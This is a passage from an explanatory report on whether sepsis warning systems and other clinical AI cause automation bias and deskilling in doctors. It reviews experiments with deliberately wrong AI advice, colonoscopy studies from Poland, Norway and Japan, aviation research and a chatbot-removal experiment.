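| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians gave more unneeded treatments when the score was wrongly high and missed more needed treatments when it was wrongly low. Withholding the wrong scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones.

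Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, or may have concentrated on the diseases that still had a score. The order of the cases could also explain the missed treatments. The cases without AI always came first, so if clinicians treated less as the survey went on, both groups would have missed more treatments in the later cases. No group continued without AI, so the study can't rule this out.

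A missing sepsis alert also differs from the message in this experiment, which stated that the model was giving no opinion. Clinicians had to confirm that they understood this. A missing alert usually means that the patient's score is below the threshold, so doctors may find it more reassuring. In that respect it resembles a low score, and when low scores were wrong, the rate of missed treatments was 10 percentage points higher than without AI.

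Researchers have also tested deliberately wrong advice from language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that compared physicians who received erroneous recommendations with others who received error-free ones. The physicians first had training in evaluating a model's output, according to the trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*). They could choose whether to use the model. Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) cite the published trial as part of the evidence that clinicians often make poor use of AI.

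*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports a more encouraging experiment, in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when a model gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. When advice came with an explanation, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the advice was correct and fell by about 21% if it was wrong.

### Who is most affected?

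If expertise makes physicians less vulnerable to wrong advice than laypeople, it might also make senior doctors less vulnerable than junior ones. The clearest support comes from a breast imaging experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who still misread more than half of these mammograms.

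In the respiratory failure experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians, who train for longer. Accuracy fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision support software before and by 12 points among those who had not. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

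Experience had little effect in the sepsis experiments. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found that AI advice changed the doses that 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for sepsis, but years of experience barely affected how closely they followed it. In the simulated ward, junior physicians stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%), and the only two physicians whom the nurse talked into accepting an unsafe recommendation were junior.

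All the doctors in these two studies worked in intensive care, so even the juniors knew sepsis well. On ordinary wards, alerts often go first to nurses and junior doctors who see less sepsis, and the imaging results may be a better guide to how these staff would respond. Asking a senior colleague can make up for inexperience, but only when one is available and the junior has noticed a problem, which they may not do without an alert.

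Tiredness might make automation bias worse, but the sepsis and respiratory failure experiments did not compare tired staff with rested staff. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people rely more on software when its output is hard to check. Tiredness could add to this reliance, because checking for sepsis may require an examination and new blood tests, which an exhausted doctor with a full ward is more likely to put off. However, tiredness could also lead doctors to reject good advice. In the evening and at night, clinicians at the Johns Hopkins hospitals were more likely to dismiss alerts on patients who had sepsis.

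### From vignettes to the bedside

Most of these experiments used written cases, and doctors may be better at catching errors when they can examine a patient. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would want more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan, before choosing a treatment. Doctors treating real patients would also have more at stake, but they would have more interruptions and less time to think.

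*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a live trial, found less copying than such experiments might lead us to expect. It compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who did not. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the trial did not test how physicians responded to wrong output.

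Another difference is how often the software is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with correct suggestions, and most of their later suggestions were correct too, whereas most sepsis alerts are false. Clinicians who get such alerts every day learn to doubt them, as Zhang and colleagues found when they interviewed users of Epic's module. But clinicians would rarely see a patient develop sepsis without an alert, so they could learn to distrust alerts and still trust the absence of one. The imaging experiment therefore probably overstates how often doctors would follow a false sepsis alert, and it provides little evidence about how often the absence of an alert reassures them.

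### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias occurs while clinicians are using a tool, so researchers test for it by giving people wrong output. Deskilling shows when clinicians have to work without the tool, so researchers compare their unaided performance before and after they have used it for some time, as one team has done in colonoscopy.

Automation bias and deskilling can occur separately. The clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment made worse decisions when they saw wrong predictions, but they can't have lost their diagnostic skill during a survey that took about 20 minutes, so this was automation bias without deskilling. Deskilling without automation bias could occur in a doctor who has worked with accurate alerts for ten years. She examines every flagged patient carefully and never treats anyone just because of an alert, but she has got out of the habit of looking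 for sepsis herself. This causes no mistakes as long as the system catches all her septic patients, so her loss of skill shows only when the system goes down or she moves to a hospital without one.

Loss of skill would also make the system's errors harder to catch. The physicians in the simulated ward could compare each recommendation with a dose they had already chosen. A doctor who can no longer tell whether a patient has sepsis has no judgment of their own to compare an alert with, and no reason to look further when the system gives no alert.

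Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis. The warning system flags 62, and staff treat them all. Doctors have to recognise the other 38 without an alert.

| Share of septic patients whom doctors recognise unprompted | Patients missed with the system running | Patients missed with the system down |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11 | 30 |
| 50% | 19 | 50 |

The system's sensitivity is 62% in both rows, so testing the software alone would not reveal that the doctors had got worse. The hospital might not notice either, because the less skilled doctors miss 19 patients with the system running, fewer than the 30 that the more skilled doctors missed before the hospital had a system.

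The example assumes that doctors recognise sepsis equally well whether or not the system detects it. The cases the system misses may well be harder for doctors to recognise too, and more than 19 patients would then go unrecognised. The number would rise further if doctors also took the missing alert as a sign that the patient was safe.

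## How could relying on alerts weaken a doctor's skill?

To recognise sepsis, a doctor has to notice that a patient looks wrong, gather signs, weigh infection against other causes, decide when to treat, and revise the diagnosis as the patient changes. An alert replaces noticing far more than it replaces the other steps, so noticing is probably the ability most at risk when doctors rely on alerts.

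### What an alert replaces

Clinicians often notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. Nemeckova, Conner and Steven interviewed 26 nurses at two English hospitals for *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts* (2026). One found it hard to describe patients with sepsis beyond saying that they "look different". Family doctors interviewed for *Implementing a sepsis prediction score in out-of-hours primary care* became more suspicious when symptoms developed fast, when relatives were worried or when the patient was frail. Mrs Hale's doctor might notice her grey face or listen to her daughter. An alert gives the doctor a reason to think of sepsis even if the doctor has done neither.

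Gathering signs means taking a history, examining the patient and ordering tests. Current alerts leave nearly all of this to staff, but newer tools may take over some of it. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype that lists the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. A doctor who followed the list would get less practice at working out what to look for.

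The doctor then has to weigh infection against other explanations. One of the English nurses gave the example of a patient with a fever who has not passed urine. That could be sepsis, but patients often pass no urine for a while after an operation. An alert suggests only one explanation, which may make the comparison harder. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses and doctors in Brisbane about a score for general deterioration. They report a concern that such scores can cause tunnel vision, and they advise designers not to suggest a diagnosis before someone has examined the patient.

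Next, the doctor decides on treatment, and the score doesn't show which choice is right. In interviews with Zhang and colleagues, clinicians described three options: treat now, gather more information, or hold off and watch.

Staff also still have to revise the diagnosis themselves. Some of the English nurses described giving fluids or paracetamol and watching what happened. If a fast pulse doesn't slow after fluids, for instance, dehydration becomes a less likely explanation. A warning system recalculates its score as new results arrive, but staff may not learn of the change if the hospital has muted repeat alerts.

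### How good is unaided judgement?

Experienced doctors can recognise sepsis within minutes of a patient's arrival. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), 59 senior emergency physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis 15 minutes after a critically ill patient arrived. The study excluded patients whose diagnosis was self-evident. Across 2,484 encounters, the physicians' ratings had an AUROC of 0.90. A machine-learned model limited to the data available at 15 minutes reached 0.84, and SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA each reached 0.67.

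The comparison may favour the physicians, because patients counted as septic only if they had a discharge diagnosis of sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis early may order the tests that lead to that diagnosis.

A Swiss study reduced this problem by having experts settle the uncertain diagnoses without knowing the doctors' first impressions. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, asked emergency doctors to judge 444 patients before any blood results or scans were available. The doctors' impressions had an AUROC of 0.87 for bacterial infection, compared with 0.76 for the best blood marker and 0.65 for NEWS. But every patient already had abnormal vital signs and symptoms of a possible infection. The study therefore shows that doctors are good at telling bacterial infection from other illnesses,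 but it does not show how well they pick out a sick patient in a crowded department.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants with automatic controls, is the classic account of how automation can erode skill. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But taking over requires skill that comes from running the plant regularly, which the operator no longer does. After years of watching, a formerly experienced operator may in effect be inexperienced. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running because something has gone wrong.

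Bainbridge argues that mental skills need regular use because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. Doctors who train with alerts from the start could similarly lack experience in recognizing sepsis without them.

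The comparison with medicine is limited because the operator of an automated system may go months without touching the controls, whereas a doctor who uses alerts still examines patients on every shift. The argument that automation weakens skill therefore applies mainly to the work that alerts replace.

### Less practice

The more sepsis cases a warning system flags before a doctor suspects them, the less practice the doctor gets at recognising sepsis unprompted. Suppose a doctor sees 50 patients with sepsis a year. Without a warning system, the doctor has to recognise all 50 alone, about one a week. If a system flags 60% of them first, 20 remain, or about one every two and a half weeks. If it flags 95% first, only 2 or 3 remain, or about one every five months.

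Some systems remove much less of a doctor's practice at recognizing sepsis unaided. Version 1 of Epic's model, as the Houston emergency departments used it, would have given a doctor with 50 septic patients no alert before onset for about 40 of them.

The patients a good system misses may also be the hardest for doctors to recognise. Bainbridge points out that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Nemeckova and colleagues cite research in which a third of emergency patients with septic shock had vague symptoms that did not point to infection. If the system misses mainly patients like these, doctors will have to diagnose the hardest cases with little recent practice.

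### How fast do unused skills fade?

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the largest review of how quickly people lose unused skills, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. After about six and a half months without using a skill, people had lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training. For example, if training had raised someone's accuracy from 40% to 80%, it would have fallen to 60% by then. People lost half of their gain in speed after about 13 months.

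In the example of the 95% system, unflagged cases are nearly five months apart on average. If patients arrive at random, about a quarter of the gaps will last longer than six and a half months. The doctor wouldn't necessarily lose half the skill in one of those gaps, because the review covered skills that involve physical movement and that people had stopped using altogether. A doctor with alerts keeps practising most parts of diagnosis.

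Diagnostic skill might fade faster than physical skills. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) reviewed 53 articles and found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. The *Skills fade literature review*, published by the GMC, the British medical regulator, found that skills declined steeply at first and then more slowly over 6 to 18 months away from practice, but that people who were more proficient to begin with retained more. It found little research on doctors themselves.

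*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) argues that flaws in the design and analysis of studies have prevented a definitive answer on how much of a skill people keep when they don't use it. The research gives good reason to expect that doctors' ability to recognise sepsis unprompted would weaken without practice, but it isn't enough to estimate how quickly.

### Less vigilance

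Doctors may also stop looking as carefully. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concludes that industrial plants need automatic alarms to detect rare faults, but asks who would notice if the alarm failed. In her view, operators won't monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

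The half-hour limit hardly applies to a busy ward, where plenty happens and nobody watches a single dial. Her point about trust is more relevant, at least for patients without an alert, because doctors seldom see these patients develop sepsis.

Nurses and doctors have raised similar concerns about general deterioration scores, which are not specific to sepsis. Staff in Brisbane told Blythe and colleagues that strict protocols made them less observant and discouraged them from thinking about why a patient was getting worse. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, interviewed 16 British nurses and identified over-reliance on NEWS among junior nurses as a risk. These accounts come from small groups, mostly nurses. They make a decline in vigilance plausible, but neither team compared how carefully staff watched patients before and after the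 scores were introduced.

### Weaker feedback

To improve, doctors have to find out whether their own judgements were right. Suppose a doctor decides that a patient has heart failure, and the blood cultures grow bacteria the next day. The doctor can review the case and work out which signs pointed to infection. If an alert had appeared before the doctor saw the patient, the cultures would have shown that the alert was right, but not whether the doctor would have suspected sepsis without it.

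An alert that comes after the doctor has made a diagnosis could provide useful feedback. If Mrs Hale's doctor decides against sepsis at twenty past two, the alert at a quarter to four gives the doctor a reason to reconsider. But only about one in seven flagged stays in the Boston hospitals involved sepsis, so the alert alone is a poor guide to whether the doctor was wrong. To find out, the doctor has to keep following the patient, and may have gone home before the answer is clear.

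### From searching to answering prompts

Without an alert, a doctor has to consider whether infection could explain each patient's condition. An alert singles out one patient and suggests the diagnosis, so the doctor only has to agree or disagree. Over time, doctors might come to wait for an alert before considering sepsis.

The way staff have to respond to an alert can make this more likely. At the hospital that Zhang and colleagues studied, nurses had to choose a response such as "treatments already initiated" or "notified physician", which they could do without looking at the patient again. Bainbridge noted the same weakness in making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

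But fixed criteria don't always replace thinking. One of the English nurses described checking the three qSOFA signs and then investigating whether the patient really had sepsis. Many of the nurses moved between following a protocol and reasoning more freely, depending on the patient. Nemeckova and colleagues also found that nurses' reasoning didn't become steadily more complex with years of experience, so it isn't only beginners who follow protocols.

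Support for these mechanisms still comes mostly from argument. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 22 articles on deskilling, which consisted of interviews, literature reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They found no agreement on whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it.

### Reasons to expect little harm

False alerts give doctors a lot of practice at diagnosis. If the doctor in the illustration has 30 flagged patients with sepsis and the system is as precise as the one in Boston, about 177 other flagged patients will not have sepsis, and the doctor has to work out what is wrong with each of them. Bainbridge made the same point about industrial plants, where frequent alarms keep operators experienced. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require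 the most operator training.

Assessing flagged patients takes time and exercises only part of a doctor's diagnostic skill, because the system has already picked out the patients. A doctor who assesses 200 flagged patients a year gets plenty of practice at telling sepsis from heart failure but very little at spotting a sick patient whom nobody has flagged.

Many cases are also obvious. When a patient arrives with a high fever, low blood pressure and an infected wound, the doctor will usually suspect sepsis before any alert appears, so the alert takes away no practice. In the Michigan test of version 1, clinicians had usually acted before the patient met the sepsis criteria. If future systems alerted doctors before they suspected sepsis even in obvious cases, doctors could lose their familiarity with typical sepsis. Natali and colleagues cite a similar warning from pathology that specialists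 could become less capable with most lesions if AI handled all the simple ones.

Alerts may even add to a doctor's experience by drawing attention to patients who would otherwise have been missed. In *Longer time to antibiotics and higher mortality among septic patients*, Wallgren, Antonsson and colleagues (2016) studied septic patients who came to an emergency department with a general decline rather than a more specific complaint. These patients waited longer for antibiotics and died more often than other septic patients, and the study suggests that a screening tool could help identify them. A doctor who finds sepsis in such a patient because of an alert has seen a presentation they might not have recognised before. Some of the 30 flagged patients in the illustration may be like this, and in those cases the alert doesn't replace a diagnosis the doctor would have made unaided.

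In *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, Danish nurses said that general warning scores had helped their professional development.

Unaided judgement also produces false alarms. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* factors that affect when seriously ill children reach hospital describes a study of doctors' gut feelings. If the doctors had always acted on them, they could have prevented two of six missed cases but would have raised 44 false alarms, or 22 for each child helped. Intuition is therefore not always more precise than software.

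### Does unaided skill still matter?

Even if doctors lose the skill, they may not need it as long as the software works. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, compares some deskilling to forgetting how to read a map. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, he says he can no longer read one "and that's fine".

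An excellent warning system could be worth having even if the doctors who used it lost their ability to recognise sepsis. Suppose a doctor sees 50 septic patients a year and recognises 80% of them unaided, missing 10. If a system flagged 95% of septic patients and staff treated everyone it flagged, the doctor would miss only 2 or 3 a year, even after losing the skill completely. If the system were down for 1% of the year, the doctor would miss about one more patient every two years.

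By contrast, a system that flags 60% of the patients leaves the doctor to recognise the other 20, and at the original level of skill the doctor misses 4 of them. If unprompted recognition falls from 80% to 50%, the doctor misses 10, the same number as before the hospital bought the system, so the loss of skill cancels the entire benefit. A mediocre system removes less practice, but patients depend much more on the doctor's own ability. The systems hospitals use today are closer to this case.

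Downtime can also do more harm than its length suggests, because an outage affects every patient in the hospital at once. If all the doctors have relied on the same alerts, none of them can make up for the others' lost skill. Hospitals may lose their alerts at busy times, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its own early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Doctors would also need time to adjust if the alerts stopped. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and warns that someone who suddenly has to take over lacks this knowledge. Similarly, a doctor who has relied on alerts to pick out the sickest patients may have to reassess the whole ward.

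Relying on alerts may also leave doctors unprepared when they change hospitals. Wachter says that doctors need to stay sharp because AI tools aren't always available. A new hospital may have no sepsis warning system, or it may have the same software set to a different alert threshold. A doctor who has learned how far to trust a missing alert in one hospital could therefore be badly wrong in the next.

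## Has a loss of skill been measured?

No published study appears to have measured whether clinicians become worse at recognising sepsis after working with alerts, or to have shown that their skill holds up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from clinical AI in only one study, of colonoscopy. At least two other teams have looked for a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy and not found one. Most other measurements come from studies of airline pilots and of people solving problems online.

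### What sepsis researchers have tested

Hospitals that have sepsis alerts rarely switch them off, so researchers have had few chances to compare how well physicians recognize sepsis unaided before and after working with alerts.

The University of Michigan paused its alerts early in the pandemic, but the study described in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* counted alerts and did not measure how quickly staff recognised sepsis without them. A change in recognition would have been hard to interpret because the pandemic had also changed who was in hospital and how staff worked. The effects of an ordinary computer outage would be easier to interpret, but an outage may last only a few hours, and few patients develop sepsis in that time.

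The SCREEN trial could have included such a test by turning off alerts in some wards at the end and comparing their response to sepsis with that in the silent period at the start. Under its protocol, however, every ward kept its alerts once it had them.

The Duke team behind Sepsis Watch considered several ways of randomising its evaluation. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* explains that the team chose a before-and-after comparison instead, partly because expert clinicians can struggle to do a task both with and without computer support. The planned outcomes were treatment, deaths, intensive care and length of stay, all to be measured with the system running.

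Trials that randomise patients may even hide a loss of skill. At Stanford and MetroHealth, the same staff treated patients with visible alerts and patients with silent ones. If working with alerts had made staff less watchful, they would have been slower to treat the patients whose alerts they couldn't see. The alerts would then have looked more useful than they were, because the trials compared these two groups with each other, not with patients from before the trial.

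The 2026 treatment experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues recorded how each physician treated one randomly chosen case without AI and the others with it. But most physicians finished in about 18 minutes, and nobody tested them before and after months of using the software.

A direct test would not have to be very large. Researchers would need about 290 patients with sepsis in each period, or somewhat more because patients share doctors, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unprompted recognition from 80% to 70%. The three Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied had 1,049 septic stays. Measuring recognition would be harder, because hospital records rarely show when a doctor first suspected sepsis, and Sepsis-3 leaves out patients whom nobody suspected of having it.

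### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this rate falls in examinations without the software after endoscopists start using it regularly.

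Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 for a randomised trial of cancer screening. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, including for patients who were having a colonoscopy for other reasons. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at those other patients and compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

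| Examinations without AI | Before the software arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

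The fall was very uneven. The paper's counts show that the rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 29.4% to 21.0% at another. At the other two it dropped only from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's fall could easily be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with low rates had less room to get worse, but acknowledge that the pattern could be regression to the mean. A centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without AI. If this explains part of the fall, the true effect is smaller than 6 points.

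### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate by leaving doctors more tired or with less time. The objection may be weaker than it looks, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the additional ones presumably replaced screening examinations the same endoscopists would otherwise have done.

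A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The later group had a higher share of men (45.4% against 38.0%), who are more likely to have adenomas, but it was also slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. The adjusted result accounts for both differences. It can't fully account for why patients needed the examination, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

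The results with AI are also roughly what we would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the endoscopists were as skilled as before. In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used the software, still below the 28.4% they had found before they had it. An earlier randomised trial found that this device raises detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it had the same effect in Poland, a rate of 25.3% with AI corresponds to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% that the endoscopists achieved without AI in the second period.

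Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They argue that if using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, then trials that compare examinations with and without AI exaggerate its benefit, because the comparison group does worse than it would have if its endoscopists had never used AI. Their data don't show which explanation is correct.

The study also has no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried when the software was off, they could have found fewer adenomas without being any less able to recognise one. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. The distinction hardly matters to a patient with a missed adenoma, but it affects how easily the problem could be reversed, because a doctor can change a habit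 much faster than relearn a skill.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another published objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per examination or in the detection of advanced adenomas. This objection isn't very strong. Adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, although the estimate for adenomas per examination was less precise. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

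Others accept the fall but question whether it is harmful. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may shift their attention to other tasks when software reliably does part of the work. For instance, they might search each video frame less closely and take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. Their view is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure how much of the bowel wall the endoscopists exposed.

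In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They refer to performance after AI was withdrawn, which is slightly misleading because the endoscopists were still using the software on other days.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian team (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

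| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, who are the better comparison with the Polish study, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that is compatible with a change between a fall of about 5 percentage points and a rise of about 2. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below this confidence interval, although the two studies' intervals overlap.

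Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any effect could have worn off as they got used to working alone again. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to it, they probably never came to rely on it, and their results are weaker evidence about doctors who do depend on a tool.

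Two other features of the trial could have hidden a loss of skill. Its measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so endoscopists could have become worse at finding them without affecting the results. The inexperienced endoscopists also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have offset any loss.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese study more like the Polish one. From 2021 to 2023, one hospital had the detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, so endoscopists kept switching between working with and without it. The team matched similar patients and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them without AI. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the software arrived kept improving in examinations without it, and the others did not change significantly.

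This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that endoscopists do worse whenever they alternate between working with and without AI. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could mask some deskilling. The study was not randomised, and the matching may not have made the groups equivalent. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attribute this difference mainly to unmeasured differences between patients and urge caution in interpreting their findings.

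Of these three studies of unaided colonoscopy after exposure to AI, only the Polish one found a decline. Other teams have also studied the question, and the *Reply to Henry and East* notes that the studies differ too much in length, participants and methods for definitive conclusions. The Polish decline may be a real effect that depends on how endoscopists use the software, or it may mostly reflect a change in patients. The studies from Norway and Japan make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, but are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

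Recent reviews are also cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as an early signal and notes that seasonal variation or changes in patients could explain it. The 2025 review by Natali and colleagues relied on interviews, essays and earlier reviews, so it can't establish whether physicians have lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, an example from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It adds that meta-analytic evidence on earlier technologies points away from deskilling.

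Radiology seems to have no comparable test of doctors before and after long use of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2020 mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. That could show how expecting help affects physicians' attention while they read a mammogram, but not whether they would have done worse once they no longer expected help.

### Airline pilots

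Autopilots have flown most of the average airline flight for decades, so pilots have had far longer than doctors to lose skills to automation. In the best-known test for such a loss, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues graded the flying of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying how much automation the pilots could use.

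The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was running tended to do worse on these tasks.

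Recognising sepsis is more like tracking an aircraft's position than handling its controls, because the doctor has to keep an up-to-date mental picture of a changing situation. On this evidence, a doctor who relied on alerts might still be able to examine a patient and insert a drip, but be slower to realise that the patient was deteriorating.

But Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they had flown with automation, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map. The link with mind-wandering doesn't prove that automation caused the poor performance, since less conscientious pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse.

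In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite another aviation study, *Flying the Needles* by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), as evidence that too much automation weakens manual skills. In it, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

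This is consistent with the finding that manual skills were mostly intact, because a pilot can fly acceptably and still be less precise than a colleague who practises more. Long-haul pilots land far less often than short-haul pilots, so the study is better evidence about lack of practice than about automation. Doctors in a busy emergency department are more like short-haul pilots, because they assess new patients on every shift whether or not an alert appears.

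### Taking away a chatbot

The largest randomised experiments on losing AI help involved members of the public. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

In the first experiment, one group could use a chatbot while solving problems. The chatbot had the correct solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive one. After 12 problems it disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these last problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The chatbot group also skipped more of them (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

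The way Liu and colleagues excluded participants probably exaggerated this gap. They removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass with the chatbot's help. They therefore ran a second experiment that based exclusions on a test taken before the chatbot appeared. The gap in correct answers was much smaller, at 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

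In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so people who were less motivated from the start may have been more likely to ask for answers.

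Liu and colleagues assigned AI help at random, so their experiments are the best evidence here that it can worsen later performance. They didn't quite measure deskilling, because the comparison group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems without help. Part of the gap may reflect what that group learned rather than what the chatbot users lost. The sessions also lasted only about a quarter of an hour, and payment didn't depend on correct answers. A doctor with 20 years' experience who is treating a sick patient has more skill to fall back on and much stronger reasons to keep trying.

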